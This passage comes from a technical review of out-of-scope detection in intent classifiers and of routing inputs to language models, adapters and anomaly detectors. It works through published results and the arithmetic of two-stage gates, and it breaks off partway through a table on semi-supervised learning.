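On BANKING77, doubling the 5-shot training set lowered recall for same-domain queries from 83.1% to 79.1% but raised precision from 46.3% to 55.8%. The 5-shot detector had high recall largely because it flagged so many queries. With 2,000 familiar and 1,080 held-out test queries, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about half of the familiar queries, compared with about a third after the training set doubled.

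Zhang and colleagues chose each threshold to maximize the sum of in-scope accuracy and recall, which makes the sum a fairer measure of progress. Going from five to ten examples raised the sum by about 13 points on credit cards and BANKING77, but by less than one point on banking.

Shared keywords don't fully explain why RoBERTa confuses some intents with others. When researchers masked the five words that each pair of confusable intents most often shared, the model still made most of the same mistakes. For example, it assigned a question about a water bill to the "bill balance" intent with 84% confidence, even though "bill" and "due" were among the masked words.

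These tests are also easier than real use. The 5-shot classifier for banking had 50 training examples, but its threshold came from a development set with 500 in-scope queries and hundreds of out-of-scope ones. The two columns use different thresholds, while a deployed system has to use one threshold for both kinds of query.

### Sending uncertain queries to a language model

A large language model can read a description of each intent and decide that none applies, without having seen an example of an out-of-scope query, but it is slow and expensive. In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024) therefore run a small classifier first and send only the queries it is uncertain about to a language model. The main concern here is whether the system supports a query, whereas other routers choose among language models based on the query's difficulty.

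The small classifier is SetFit, a sentence encoder fine-tuned on pairs of training examples. The hybrid works as follows:

1. Train SetFit on the familiar examples and on damaged copies of them labelled as out of scope. "Looking for a gaming laptop", for example, might become "looking for a".
2. Run each new query through SetFit up to 20 times, each time with a random 10% of the network's internal values switched off. This is called Monte Carlo dropout.
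3. If the runs agree on an intent, use that answer.
4. If they disagree, send the query to the language model, along with descriptions of the intents and the most similar training examples.

Before combining the models, Arora and colleagues measured each one alone on six datasets of real queries with between 8 and 59 intents. Three are public and come from live chatbots for mattresses, fitness supplements and online games. The other three are Amazon shopping data. This is the out-of-scope recall in percent:

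| Dataset | SetFit | SetFit with damaged copies | Claude 3 Haiku | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFMattress | 56.3 | 68.1 | 73.6 | 64.6 |
| Curekart | 29.3 | 59.2 | 71.6 | 77.1 |
| Powerplay11 | 79.8 | 66.5 | 56.1 | 60.2 |
| ALC | 59.4 | 84.4 | 96.1 | 94.5 |
| ADP | 2.2 | 15.4 | 59.3 | 61.5 |
| OADP | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 26.8 |
| Average | 37.8 | 48.9 | 60.1 | 64.1 |

The language models were better on average, but on Powerplay11, SetFit without the damaged copies beat them all. On OADP, every model missed most out-of-scope queries. OADP has no training examples of its own, so the models used those from ADP, and its queries come from a different source, a question-and-answer forum.

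Overall F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. In the tests by Arora and colleagues, SetFit with damaged copies scored 0.658, Mistral Large scored 0.735, and the hybrid of the two scored 0.701 with 43% of Mistral Large's response time. Arora and colleagues don't report the hybrid's out-of-scope recall, so it isn't clear whether the hybrid recovered the out-of-scope queries or mainly corrected mistakes among familiar ones.

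Disagreement between runs can also miss out-of-scope queries. If such a query lands deep inside one intent's region, all 20 runs may wrongly assign it to that intent, so it never reaches the language model.

### Broad intents and long lists

How developers define intents also affects how well a system rejects out-of-scope queries. Arora and colleagues wrote 20 narrow shopping intents, such as asking for laptops under a certain price or laptops that can arrive within a week. They randomly merged up to five of these into broader intents and varied the number of intents in the system. As the intents became broader or more numerous, the language models' AUROC for detecting out-of-scope queries fell much more than SetFit's.

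The language models' accuracy on familiar queries hardly changed with the breadth of the intents, so a developer who tests only supported requests wouldn't notice the problem. A plausible cause of the problem is that a broad description seems to cover things the system can't do. For example, a request for an unsupported kind of recommendation appears to fit an intent called "product recommendation".

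Arora and colleagues recommend narrow intents and short intent lists, but splitting a broad intent makes the list longer. In their own remedy, the language model first picks the best intent from a prompt that has no option to reject the query. A distance-based detector restricted to that intent then compares the model's internal representation of the query with those of the intent's training examples, and flags the query as out of scope if they are too dissimilar.

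For Mistral-7B, a smaller model, the change raised out-of-scope recall on Curekart from 37.6% to 78.2% and lowered in-scope accuracy from 86.3% to 73.6%. On Powerplay11, recall rose from 20.5% to 95.0%, but in-scope accuracy fell from 68.9% to 41.1%. Overall accuracy on Powerplay11 more than doubled because about 68% of the test queries are out of scope. The same change could lower overall accuracy in a system where most requests are in scope.

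### Five examples per intent in a deployed system

In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) started from a classifier that already handled tens of thousands of user interactions a day. Their test data include 6,492 real queries from that system, which they labelled with 42 intents.

The classifier has no out-of-scope label. A separate score measures the error in reconstructing the query's features from a combination of stored training patterns, and queries with a high error go to Llama 3.1-8B. The language model receives descriptions of the classifier's three most likely intents and either chooses one or labels the query out of scope.

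The team fine-tuned the language model on only five queries per intent, though the classifier had the full training set. Each query appears twice in the fine-tuning data, once with the classifier's three suggestions and the correct label, and once with three wrong intents and the label "out of scope". The model can therefore learn to reject out-of-scope queries without training on real ones.

When every query was routed to the language model, fine-tuning raised out-of-scope recall from 0.403 to 0.698. Precision was 0.514 before fine-tuning and 0.508 after, so about half of the flagged queries were in scope both times. In-scope accuracy rose from 76.8% to 85.6%.

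Fine-tuning also determined whether routing was worthwhile. These are the overall F1 scores on the deployed system's data:

| Share of queries sent to the language model | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.831 | 0.852 |
| Moderate | 0.826 | 0.857 |
| High | 0.790 | 0.853 |
| All | 0.748 | 0.850 |

Each increase in routing without fine-tuning replaced more of the classifier's correct answers with worse ones. After fine-tuning, F1 changed little with the amount of routing, so a builder could choose the amount based on cost.

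A model trained to reject three wrong options will probably also reject a familiar query when the correct intent is not among the classifier's three suggestions. This may partly explain why fine-tuning lowered in-scope accuracy on the three public datasets, by 5 to 6 points on two of them. Zaera and colleagues found that such losses were more likely where the classifier was weak.

### The arithmetic of a two-stage gate

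Suppose a system receives 10,000 queries, of which 1,000 are out of scope. The gate misses 40% of the out-of-scope queries and wrongly flags 5% of the in-scope ones, which is an FPR95 of 40%. It sends every query it flags to a language model, which rejects 70% of the out-of-scope queries it receives.

- The gate accepts 400 out-of-scope queries, and the system answers them as if they were known.
- It escalates the other 600, along with 450 of the 9,000 familiar queries.
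- The language model rejects 420 of the 600 and assigns a known intent to the remaining 180.

Overall recall is 420 out of 1,000, or 42%, although the gate catches 60% and the language model 70%. The system misses 580 queries in total. In general, if the gate escalates a share g of out-of-scope queries and the language model rejects a share r of those, then

overall recall = g × r

A perfect language model would raise recall to 60% and no further, because it never sees the 400 queries that the gate accepted. The table shows the overall recall for other combinations:

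| Gate misses | Language model rejects 70% | Rejects 90% | Rejects 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42% | 54% | 60% |
| 20% | 56% | 72% | 80% |
| 5% | 66.5% | 85.5% | 95% |

A small training set harms this system mainly by making the detector miss unfamiliar requests, which then never reach the language model. With five examples per intent, the Mahalanobis detector of Talur and colleagues missed 75.4% of unfamiliar requests, but only 4.9% once its covariance matrix was well estimated. If the language model rejects 70% of the unfamiliar requests it receives, overall recall would be 17% in the first case and 67% in the second.

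Lowering the gate's threshold makes it miss fewer out-of-scope queries but escalate more familiar ones. If the gate escalated 90% of the out-of-scope queries and 30% of the familiar ones, overall recall would rise to 63%, but the language model would have to handle 3,600 queries instead of 1,050. Of these, 2,700 would be familiar queries that it might wrongly reject, up from 450. If people handled the escalated queries instead, the chatbot could have answered three quarters of them.

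The rate used in the formula should be the language model's rejection rate on escalated queries, which may differ from its rate on all out-of-scope queries. Suppose the 70% came from a test on every query, as Zaera and colleagues' 0.698 did. The model would then reject 700 of the 1,000 queries, including between 300 and 600 of the 600 that the gate escalates. Overall recall could therefore be anywhere from 30% to 60%, and would be 42% if the two models' errors were unrelated. If the models tend to miss the same queries, recall is higher than 42%, but most of the queries that get through are ones neither model would have caught.

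The language model's rejection rate can be estimated from the public results of Zaera and colleagues. On Curekart, the gate escalated between 70% and 96% of out-of-scope queries to the language model, depending on the threshold. At the high-routing setting (96%), overall recall was 74.4%, so the language model must have rejected about 78% of the out-of-scope queries it received, and most of the misses were its errors rather than the gate's. At the low-routing setting (70%), recall could not exceed 70%, and would be about 54% if the language model rejected the same share.

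Running the language model on every query and rejecting any that either model flags would remove the gate's limit on recall. If the two models' errors were independent, recall would be 1 − 0.4 × 0.3, or 88%. But the language model would have to process all 10,000 queries, and the system would wrongly reject any in-scope query that either model flagged.

### When the language model overrules a correct flag

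In practice, too, language models accept some queries that a gate has caught, like the 180 in the example. Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025), in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, fine-tuned BERT five times on ten examples per intent and treated a query as uncertain if the five networks' probabilities varied too much. They compared rejecting the uncertain queries with sending them to a language model.

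On MIntRec2.0, a set of conversations from television shows, rejecting the queries that BERT flagged as out of scope gave an F1 of 49.4 for the out-of-scope label, on a scale of 0 to 100. Sending those queries to a language model instead lowered the F1 to 32.0 with Mixtral, 28.5 with DeepSeek-R1 and 8.7 with Llama 3. All three language models assigned known intents to many queries that BERT had correctly flagged.

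Overall F1 still rose, from 16.7 to between 28.7 and 35.1. BERT alone had classified only 10.5% of the familiar utterances correctly, so it had probably flagged most of them as out of scope, and the language models then classified many of those correctly. Whether routing improved the system depends on how much worse it is to miss an out-of-scope request than to flag a familiar one.

Showing the language model only the intents that BERT rated as likely gave mixed results on MIntRec2.0 but helped on a smaller set of conversations with a hospital robot. On those conversations, it raised DeepSeek-R1's out-of-scope F1 from 33.3 to 45.0, compared with 40.7 for BERT alone, while Llama 3 reached only 12.1.

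### Newer models and the option to abstain

Language models have improved since these experiments, but some are still not good at rejecting out-of-scope requests. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on CLINC150 without training examples. Its out-of-scope recall was 85.6%, compared with 58.1% for RoBERTa fine-tuned on the full training set.

However, Haiku flagged queries more readily than RoBERTa. The reported F1 scores imply that about 98% of RoBERTa's flags were correct, compared with about 84% of Haiku's, and that RoBERTa wrongly flagged roughly 0.2% of in-scope queries and Haiku 3.5%. RoBERTa would have caught more out-of-scope queries with a lower threshold for flagging, so the difference in recall overstates the difference in ability. Haiku also took 981 milliseconds for a typical query, compared with 2.4 for RoBERTa. Rodrigues and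 Vas recommend, among other designs, a fast classifier with a language model added for out-of-scope queries, but this again needs a reliable gate to decide which queries go to the language model.

In November 2026, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging*, compared 22 recent models on customer-service tasks. Nine were "decision models", which don't write text but choose from a list of options and give a probability for each. None received training examples. In the intent test, 618 customer utterances matched an intent and 144 matched none. These are some of the results, in percent:

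| Model | Correct on supported requests | Recall of requests with no intent |
|---|---|---|
| JEV (decision model) | 92.1 | 21.5 |
| OpenJev (decision model) | 92.2 | 27.1 |
| Gemini-Decision-1 (decision model) | 83.3 | 86.8 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 87.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 86.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 86.4 | 81.3 |

Eight of the nine decision models caught between 6% and 27% of the requests that matched no supported intent. The models that were most accurate on supported requests were among those that rarely abstained, so ranking models by that accuracy would favour ones that are poor at detecting unsupported requests.

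JEV's probabilities contain more information than its answers. When its probability was at least 0.9, JEV was right 97.1% of the time, and 12 of its 14 errors were on requests with no intent. A gate that accepted only these confident answers would therefore miss 12 of the 144 requests with no intent, or 8%, whereas JEV's own answers missed 78.5%. However, the reported figures imply that the gate would also escalate about a quarter of the supported requests. The test utterances are synthetic, so the rates may differ for real callers.

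A gate doesn't need a large model. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method*, use a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters and leave it unchanged. They divide each intent's training queries into two clusters and draw a boundary around each. The boundary's radius is the average distance from the cluster's centre plus λ standard deviations. The gate rejects queries that fall outside every boundary. A router assigns each accepted query to a broad domain, and a specialist classifier for that domain picks the intent.

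With three quarters of CLINC150's intents known, the system had an out-of-scope F1 of 87.1%, compared with 66.5% when the router did the rejecting and 86.0% for the best earlier method in the comparison. But its F1 on the known intents was 66.3%, compared with 88.4% for that earlier method.

Xu and colleagues blame the router and the specialist classifiers for the weak results on known intents, but the tight boundary may also contribute. They set λ to 0.5 for CLINC150. If distances are roughly normally distributed, this leaves about 31% of a cluster's own training queries outside its boundary, though another cluster may cover some of them. They chose λ using out-of-scope validation examples, which many developers would not have.

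Out-of-scope F1 also depends on how common out-of-scope queries are in the test set. A system that flagged every query as out of scope would score 86% if three quarters of the queries were out of scope and 40% if only a quarter were. So the drop in the system's score from 95.0% to 87.1% as more intents became known doesn't by itself show that detection got worse.

### Teaching an assistant new intents

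Some assistants keep learning after release, for instance when a user adds a personal command. Prajapati and Pushp (2026), in *Does Personalization Break Trust?*, studied what this does to rejection. They trained a small language model on most of a dataset's intents, then taught it a few new ones from five examples each, and measured AUROC for out-of-scope queries before and after. The figures are averages of five runs, in percent:

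| Dataset | Softmax, before | Softmax, after | Mahalanobis distance, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 96.4 | 88.6 | 97.0 |
| BANKING77 | 87.3 | 80.6 | 87.8 |
| HWU64 | 86.6 | 76.9 | 86.8 |
| SNIPS | 94.5 | 68.7 | 87.4 |
| MASSIVE | 84.2 | 78.7 | 84.7 |

The errors were concentrated in the new intents. On CLINC150, the model assigned 68.1% of the out-of-scope queries it accepted to one of the newly taught intents, compared with 3.3% if it had spread them evenly over all intents. A likely reason is that the update used only examples of the new intents, so it didn't teach the model when not to choose them.

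Most of the drop came from the softmax score. With Mahalanobis distance both before and after the update, AUROC fell by only 0.4 points on CLINC150, but by 9.1 on SNIPS, which has just seven intents. Mahalanobis distance worked well here despite the five examples because Prajapati and Pushp estimated one shared covariance matrix from both the original training data and the new examples, and applied shrinkage. Someone with only five examples of *every* intent would not have that advantage.

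Accuracy on the original intents still fell by 8 to 31 points after the update, whichever score the system used to decide what to reject.

### What real users' rejected queries contain

Benchmarks usually treat a rejected query as either a supported request or an unsupported one. In *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026) examined what a deployed German-language smartwatch assistant for older and chronically ill people rejected. The assistant gave its fallback response to 6–7% of requests. Over six months, more than 500 users produced 3,030 different utterances that triggered the fallback.

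Of the rejected utterances, 70.6% were not addressed to the assistant, such as television sound and conversations with other people. Another 24.1% were requests that the assistant supported but failed to recognize, 3.4% were clear requests for something it could not do, and the rest were too vague or asked for several things at once. Wrongly rejected requests outnumbered clear unsupported ones by about seven to one. The data include only rejected utterances, so they cannot be used to estimate how many unsupported requests the assistant accepted.

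An assistant should stay silent when nobody is talking to it, ask a question when a request is vague, explain its limits when a request is unsupported, and carry out a request that it supports. Schneider and colleagues trained small classifiers to tell these cases apart. The best one for detecting speech meant for the assistant recognized 90% of it and wrongly accepted about 9% of the background speech. Another then chose the right skill or fallback label for 84% of the intended utterances. Both were faster and more accurate than the three small language models in the comparison.

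These classifiers process only requests sent to the fallback, so they can recover supported requests that the assistant rejected, but can't catch unsupported ones that it accepted. Schneider and colleagues regard a wrong or intrusive action as the greater risk in most cases, since an unnecessary rejection usually adds only one turn to the conversation. Emergency calls are an exception, because a user who needs help may not be able to repeat the request.

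## Choosing among adapters, detectors and language models

The gate in a dialogue system can reject a query, but many other routers send every input to one of several specialised components. An input that suits none of them still goes to whichever looks closest.

### Adapters chosen by class statistics

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that specialises a pretrained network for one task. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves each weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. Heidari, Veasey and Tepper (2026), in *The Geometry Is the Memory*, study an image classifier that learns new classes in batches, called tasks, and trains a separate adapter for each. CIFAR-100, for example, becomes 20 tasks of five classes. Test images arrive without a task label, so the system has to choose adapters from the picture alone:

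1. Run the image through the pretrained network without any adapter to get its features z.
2. For each known class c, compute the density of a Gaussian at z. Each class has its own mean μ_c, but all classes share one covariance matrix S, with the same amount of shrinkage that Talur and colleagues used.
3. Average these densities over the classes of each task.
4. Take the three tasks with the highest averages, combine their adapters with equal weight, and run the image through the network again to classify it.

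The shared matrix makes this cheap, because part of the calculation cancels. Up to a constant, the log-density of class c is

μ_cᵀ S⁻¹ z − ½ μ_cᵀ S⁻¹ μ_c − ½ zᵀ S⁻¹ z

The last term is the same for every class, so the router can drop it without changing the order of the tasks. But that term helps determine how far the image lies from all the classes. Without it, the router can only rank the known tasks, so a picture of a fox gets three adapters even if it is far from every known class.

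Heidari and colleagues tested separately whether stored statistics could reveal new classes. They held out 20 of CIFAR-100's classes and 40 of the 200 in ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes. For this test they described each task by a mixture of 100 Gaussians with diagonal covariance matrices, instead of the router's shared matrix. The raw score is the image's log-likelihood LL_j under the task j that fits it best. The centred score subtracts the average over the other t − 1 tasks:

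Λ_j = LL_j − (1/(t − 1)) Σ_{q≠j} LL_q

An image is suspicious if even its largest Λ_j is low. Suppose an ordinary photograph of a dog has a log-likelihood of −100 under its own task and −130 on average under the others. A dog in a raincoat gets −140 and −170, and a fox gets −120 and −130. The fox looks more familiar than the dog in the raincoat if we compare raw likelihoods. Centring subtracts the average under the other tasks, which gives both dogs a score of 30 and the fox a score of 10.

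These are the results for held-out classes, as AUROC and then FPR95 (the share of novel images accepted), in percent:

| Score | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | 75.6 / 73.8 | 60.5 / 90.9 |
| Centred likelihood | 85.7 / 66.5 | 66.0 / 89.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 72.2 / 76.6 | 59.6 / 89.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 88.7 / 55.2 | 76.8 / 79.8 |
| Energy | 89.5 / 53.1 | 74.3 / 88.4 |
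| Nearest-neighbour distance | 71.8 / 86.1 | 53.5 / 93.0 |

Relative Mahalanobis distance works somewhat like centring. It takes the distance to the nearest class and subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data. On ImageNet-R, every score accepts at least about 80% of the novel images, and centring lowers that share by only about one percentage point.

Centring helps when the log-likelihoods of different tasks rise and fall together. If they all have variance σ² and correlation ρ, each task's centred score has variance σ² · t(1 − ρ)/(t − 1). With 16 tasks and a correlation of 0.9, that is about a tenth of σ². Centring can also bring the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images closer together, so a smaller variance doesn't guarantee better detection. Centring never changes the choice of adapters, because it keeps the order of the tasks for each image.

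An accepted image from an unknown class will get a wrong label whichever adapters the router picks. Heidari and colleagues did not pass novel images through the adapters, so their results don't show whether a poor choice makes those wrong labels more confident. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026), a study of 48 language tasks with an adapter for each, tests what happens when no adapter fits. It removes the query's own task from the router's options and divides the resulting score by the score of the adapter trained for that task.

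### Better routing without better classification

Heidari and colleagues compared the shared-covariance router with one that uses the mixtures on images of known classes. The table shows the change, in percent, from the mixtures to the shared covariance. CUB-200 is a set of bird photographs.

| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True task among the three chosen | 93.5 → 96.2 | 65.7 → 83.5 | 92.4 → 98.1 |
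| Classification accuracy | 88.7 → 88.6 | 72.7 → 73.3 | 87.0 → 87.0 |
| Accuracy with only the true task's adapter | 96.9 | 86.2 | 89.8 |

On ImageNet-R, the router found the true task for almost 18% more of the images, but accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. One reason is that the wrong adapter often still classifies the image correctly. When the system used a single adapter, it picked the right one for 69.7% of ImageNet-R images but classified 71.1% correctly. Another reason is that the right adapter, when chosen, gets only a third of the total weight. The setup in the last row of the table removes both the misrouting and the split weight, so the gap between that row and the one above doesn't measure only the accuracy lost to misrouting.

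The router did best on CUB-200, a dataset of bird images, although it has only about 30 training images per class, compared with about 120 for ImageNet-R and 500 for CIFAR-100. The number of training images therefore doesn't explain which dataset was hardest to route. Heidari and colleagues suggest that ImageNet-R is difficult because images of different classes share artistic styles.

### Sending a cable to the metal-nut detector

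In factory inspection, the specialised component can itself be an out-of-distribution detector that looks for defects in one product. In *Does Continual Anomaly Detection Require Continual Training?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) store a bank of reference features for each product, taken from small patches of pictures of flawless items. A patch of a new picture is suspicious if its features are far from every reference in the bank. If the router picks the wrong bank, normal parts of the item look like defects.

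In one example, a router sent a picture of a defective cable to the references for metal nuts. Pixel average precision, which measures how well high scores pick out the defective pixels, was 7.7%, compared with 94.2% using the cable references. Chae and colleagues chose this picture because the gap was large, so most routing errors reduce precision by less.

The router that made this error takes each stored reference and finds the closest patch in the new picture. A bank contains patches from many pictures, so a product that varies in appearance has references that match nothing in a given picture, which makes the router less likely to choose it. Chae and colleagues instead take 32 patches from the picture, find the closest reference to each in every bank, and choose the product with the smallest average distance. Their router chose correctly for all the test pictures in MVTec and VisA, and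 for all 10,900 in a larger pool that added medical images.

Less accurate routers show how loosely the number of errors is related to the damage. The losses below are in percentage points, relative to perfect routing with the same detectors:

| Router | Correctly routed | Loss of image AUROC | Loss of pixel precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| From references to picture, VisA | 79.5% | 4.3 | 12.6 |
| From references to picture, MVTec | 88.6% | 2.1 | 9.0 |
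| Smallest Gaussian distance, MVTec | 90.8% | 0.01 | – |
| Whole-picture features, VisA | 99.8% | 0.0 | 1.6 |

The router in the last row misrouted only four of 2,162 pictures. Its loss of 1.6 points is an average over 12 products, so if all four errors affected one product, precision for that product fell by almost 19 points. The drop probably occurred because normal parts of the misrouted pictures got higher scores than real defects in the other pictures. The errors left image AUROC unchanged, so they would matter for locating defects but not for sorting good items from bad.

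The Gaussian router picked the wrong product far more often, but this barely affected anomaly detection. The router computes the distance to every product's Gaussian and uses the smallest as the anomaly score. When it picks the wrong product, the right one is probably almost as close, so the score hardly changes.

Chae and colleagues also varied the number of references per product, the closest their experiments come to varying the amount of data. Cutting each bank from 196 references to 13 lowered pixel precision from 57.1% to 28.5%, even though the router still chose correctly every time. Telling cables from metal nuts evidently takes far fewer references than telling a damaged cable from a sound one. However, the 13 references summarize a full set of training pictures, and 13 patches from a single picture might do worse.

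The average distance the router computes could also serve as an OOD score for new products. The tests do not cover that use, because every test picture showed a product that the system already had a detector for.

### Language-model routers under a change of query type

Routers for language models usually try to send each query to the cheapest model that can answer it. They learn from past queries labeled with the models that succeeded, then predict which models will succeed on new queries. They do not detect novelty, so they make predictions for unfamiliar kinds of queries as they would for any other. Studies of these routers show how misrouting lowers accuracy, but few vary the size of the training set to measure how it affects that loss.

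In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) trained routers to choose among four Gemma 4 models with about 2 to 31 billion parameters. The training data was 12,000 queries from Alpaca, a collection of short instructions. Router accuracy was 78.7% on new Alpaca queries and 39.2% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

The drop mostly reflects how much harder medical questions are for a small model. The routers had learned almost nothing that could fail to transfer. The smallest model was the right choice for 79.3% of the training queries, and the routers chose it practically every time. Training on shuffled labels or random features gave the same accuracy. On MedQA, the smallest model answered 38.1% of the questions correctly, or 39.3% of those that at least one of the four models could answer. A router that always chose it would therefore score about 39%.

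Garg and Sagtani count 621 hard queries sent to the smallest model and only one error in the other direction. These counts probably come from the 3,000 Alpaca test queries, because 622 errors in 3,000 is 20.7%, the same as the share for which the smallest model was the wrong choice. The medical test set would have produced about 6,000 errors, or 60% of its 10,000 questions. Whichever test set they come from, the counts show that nearly all of a collapsed router's mistakes send a hard query to a weak model.

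Giving rare labels more weight in training made the router use all four models, but overall accuracy fell to 41.6%. It found the right model for 9% to 55% of queries, depending on the group, and averaged 31% across groups, compared with 25% for guessing. The router used only surface features such as length and punctuation, which are evidently weak predictors of difficulty.

*LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026) presents a router that chooses one of nine models to answer each question. A small network uses the internal activations of a separate open language model as it processes the question to estimate the probability that each of the nine will answer correctly. Varshney and colleagues trained the router on 4,722 science, technology and mathematics questions and tested it on 3,503 from the humanities and social sciences. The models it chose answered correctly 88.2% of the time,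 compared with 88.9% when it was trained on questions from all subjects.

They also ran a harder test, in which they removed Humanity's Last Exam, a set of research-level questions, from training and tested on 1,225 of its questions. The table compares routers trained with and without the tested kind of question, by the percentage of correct answers:

| Router | Humanities, with → without | Humanity's Last Exam, with → without |
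|---|---|---|
| Activations (the proposed router) | 88.9 → 88.2 | 44.3 → 32.9 |
| Question embeddings, one network for all models | 88.5 → 87.2 | 42.9 → 30.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 85.8 → 85.4 | 29.8 → 23.4 |
| Graph network | 91.3 → 85.6 | 50.0 → 32.9 |

The graph network was the best router on both sets when it had trained on similar questions, but without that training its score dropped the most of these four routers on both sets. Its exam score then exactly matched the activation router's, which would happen if both had sent every question to the same model.

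### What separates a small loss from a large one

Training-set size can't explain why the medical questions did so much more damage than the humanities questions, because the collapsed router had more than twice as many training queries. Also, Garg and Sagtani report the percentage of correct model choices, while Varshney and colleagues report the percentage of correct answers, and a wrong choice often still leads to a correct answer. All nine of their models were right on 52.5% of the questions in the full pool and all were wrong on 12.8%, so the choice of model mattered for only about a third. On MedQA, the largest Gemma model was right about 89% of the time and the smallest 38%, so the choice mattered for at least half the questions.

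The change of subject was also milder, since the science and humanities questions in this test come from the same multiple-choice exam, whereas Alpaca instructions average 27 tokens and MedQA questions 211. Using activations seems less important, because nearest neighbours on ordinary question embeddings lost even less on the humanities. The 88% is not evidence of much skill at routing, because the activation router beat the best single model by just 1.2 points over the whole pool.

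The reference router's training set was both larger and more varied, so the loss of 0.7 points combines the effects of size and subject. Training on 4,722 questions from all subjects would separate the two effects.

### Misleading neighbours

In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) trace how a router goes wrong on a new kind of query. They held out each benchmark in turn from two collections, RouterBench (34,771 queries from seven benchmarks) and SPROUT (43,887 queries from six). Their simplest router finds the 100 most similar training queries and picks the model that did best on them, after a deduction for cost.

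When the query's own benchmark is in the training set, it supplies over 95% of these neighbours. When it is held out, a single other benchmark supplies 78% of them on RouterBench and 84% on SPROUT. That benchmark is rarely the one whose results would best predict which model to use. For example, the benchmark closest in topic or wording may consist of multiple-choice questions when the query needs a free-form answer.

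The table shows average utility, meaning the quality of the answer minus a penalty for cost, over 13 sizes of penalty:

| Method | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best single model | 0.662 | 0.758 |
| Neighbours by meaning | 0.662 | 0.753 |
| Neighbours by meaning, same answer format only | 0.697 | 0.758 |
| Neighbours by a language model's activations | 0.701 | 0.773 |

Matching the answer format recovers about nine tenths of the advantage of activations on RouterBench but only a quarter on SPROUT, so format explains at most part of that advantage. The gains also come from saving money, since no router beat the best single model on held-out benchmarks when cost carried no penalty.

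Commercial routers have a similar weakness. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them in 14 settings on 800 queries. None did better than choosing at random between two good models, with the odds set to match the router's average cost. The deficits ranged from 1 to 10.5 percentage points, though the smallest was within the margin of error. Most of the routers sent nearly all queries from a given source to the same model, regardless of difficulty. A router that works this way depends on the composition of its training set as well as its size. If the mathematics questions in the training set are hard, the router learns to send all mathematics to an expensive model, including simple sums.

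*The Routing Plateau* (2026) is a rare study that varies the amount of training data, adding a set of 302,371 labelled queries that is ten times larger than its original. Many of the 21 routing methods it compares reach the same accuracy, far below that of a perfect router. The paper attributes this limit to the methods' shared reliance on how capable each model is overall, rather than on what a particular query requires. Even its smaller training set is far larger than a few-shot set.

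### Routers with a fallback

Garg and Sagtani recommend a classifier that recognises medical and other knowledge-heavy questions and sends them to a larger model by default. The classifier covers only the subjects its builder has thought of.

The router in *Beyond Query Memorization* (2026) checks for unfamiliar queries directly. It looks for past tasks that match the new query and chooses the model with the best balance of performance and cost on them. If it finds no match, it treats the query as out-of-distribution and sends it to a strong model. A false alarm therefore wastes money, while an undetected out-of-distribution query may get a wrong answer. With fewer past tasks on record, fewer queries would have a match, so a shortage of data would mainly make the system more expensive, as long as the matching stayed strict. If the router accepted looser matches to save money, it would again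 rely on misleading neighbours.

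## Learning from data that contain unknown classes

A missed out-of-distribution input causes one wrong answer if the system's models stay fixed. But if the system also trains on the inputs it accepts, a fox accepted as a dog becomes a training example for "dog", and the next version of the model may accept foxes more readily.

### Pseudo-labels and the confidence filter

Semi-supervised learning trains a classifier on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The most common methods use pseudo-labels, which are labels that the model assigns to unlabelled data and then trains on. FixMatch, one of the methods compared with AIOL earlier, works as follows:

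1. Make two altered copies of each unlabelled image, one with light changes such as a small shift and one with heavy changes.
2. Compute the class probabilities p for the light copy.
3. If the highest probability reaches a threshold τ, usually 0.95, take that class as the pseudo-label y. Otherwise, skip the image.
4. Train the network to predict y for the heavy copy.

If q stands for the probabilities that the network gives the heavy copy, the loss for a batch of B unlabelled images is

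(1/B) Σ 1[max p ≥ τ] · (−log q_y)

where 1[…] is one if the condition holds and zero otherwise.

The third step is the maximum softmax probability detector with a fixed threshold. It is meant to remove uncertain labels for familiar images, but it is also FixMatch's only protection against unfamiliar ones. In *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning in Open Environments*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2024) cite reports that unseen classes can make semi-supervised learning worse than training on the labelled examples alone. They also point out that a separate detector is hard to add, because most detectors need far more labelled data than this setting has.

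### Half the pool from elsewhere

In *C-Score*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) used about 620 training runs to measure how much unfamiliar images in the unlabelled data harm a classifier. In the main experiment, the classifier had 40 labelled CIFAR-10 images (four per class) and 50,000 unlabelled ones. Chen and colleagues added unfamiliar images from six sources until these made up between 10% and 50% of the unlabelled pool. They kept all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, whereas some earlier tests had replaced familiar images with unfamiliar ones, so the familiar data shrank as the contamination grew.

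They compared FixMatch with three related methods. FlexMatch adjusts the threshold for each class, SoftMatch weights images by confidence instead of rejecting them, and DS3L weights them by their similarity to the class centres. These are the accuracies on familiar test images, in percent, when half the pool was unfamiliar, averaged over five random seeds.

| Method | No unfamiliar images | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | House numbers | Handwritten digits | Noise |
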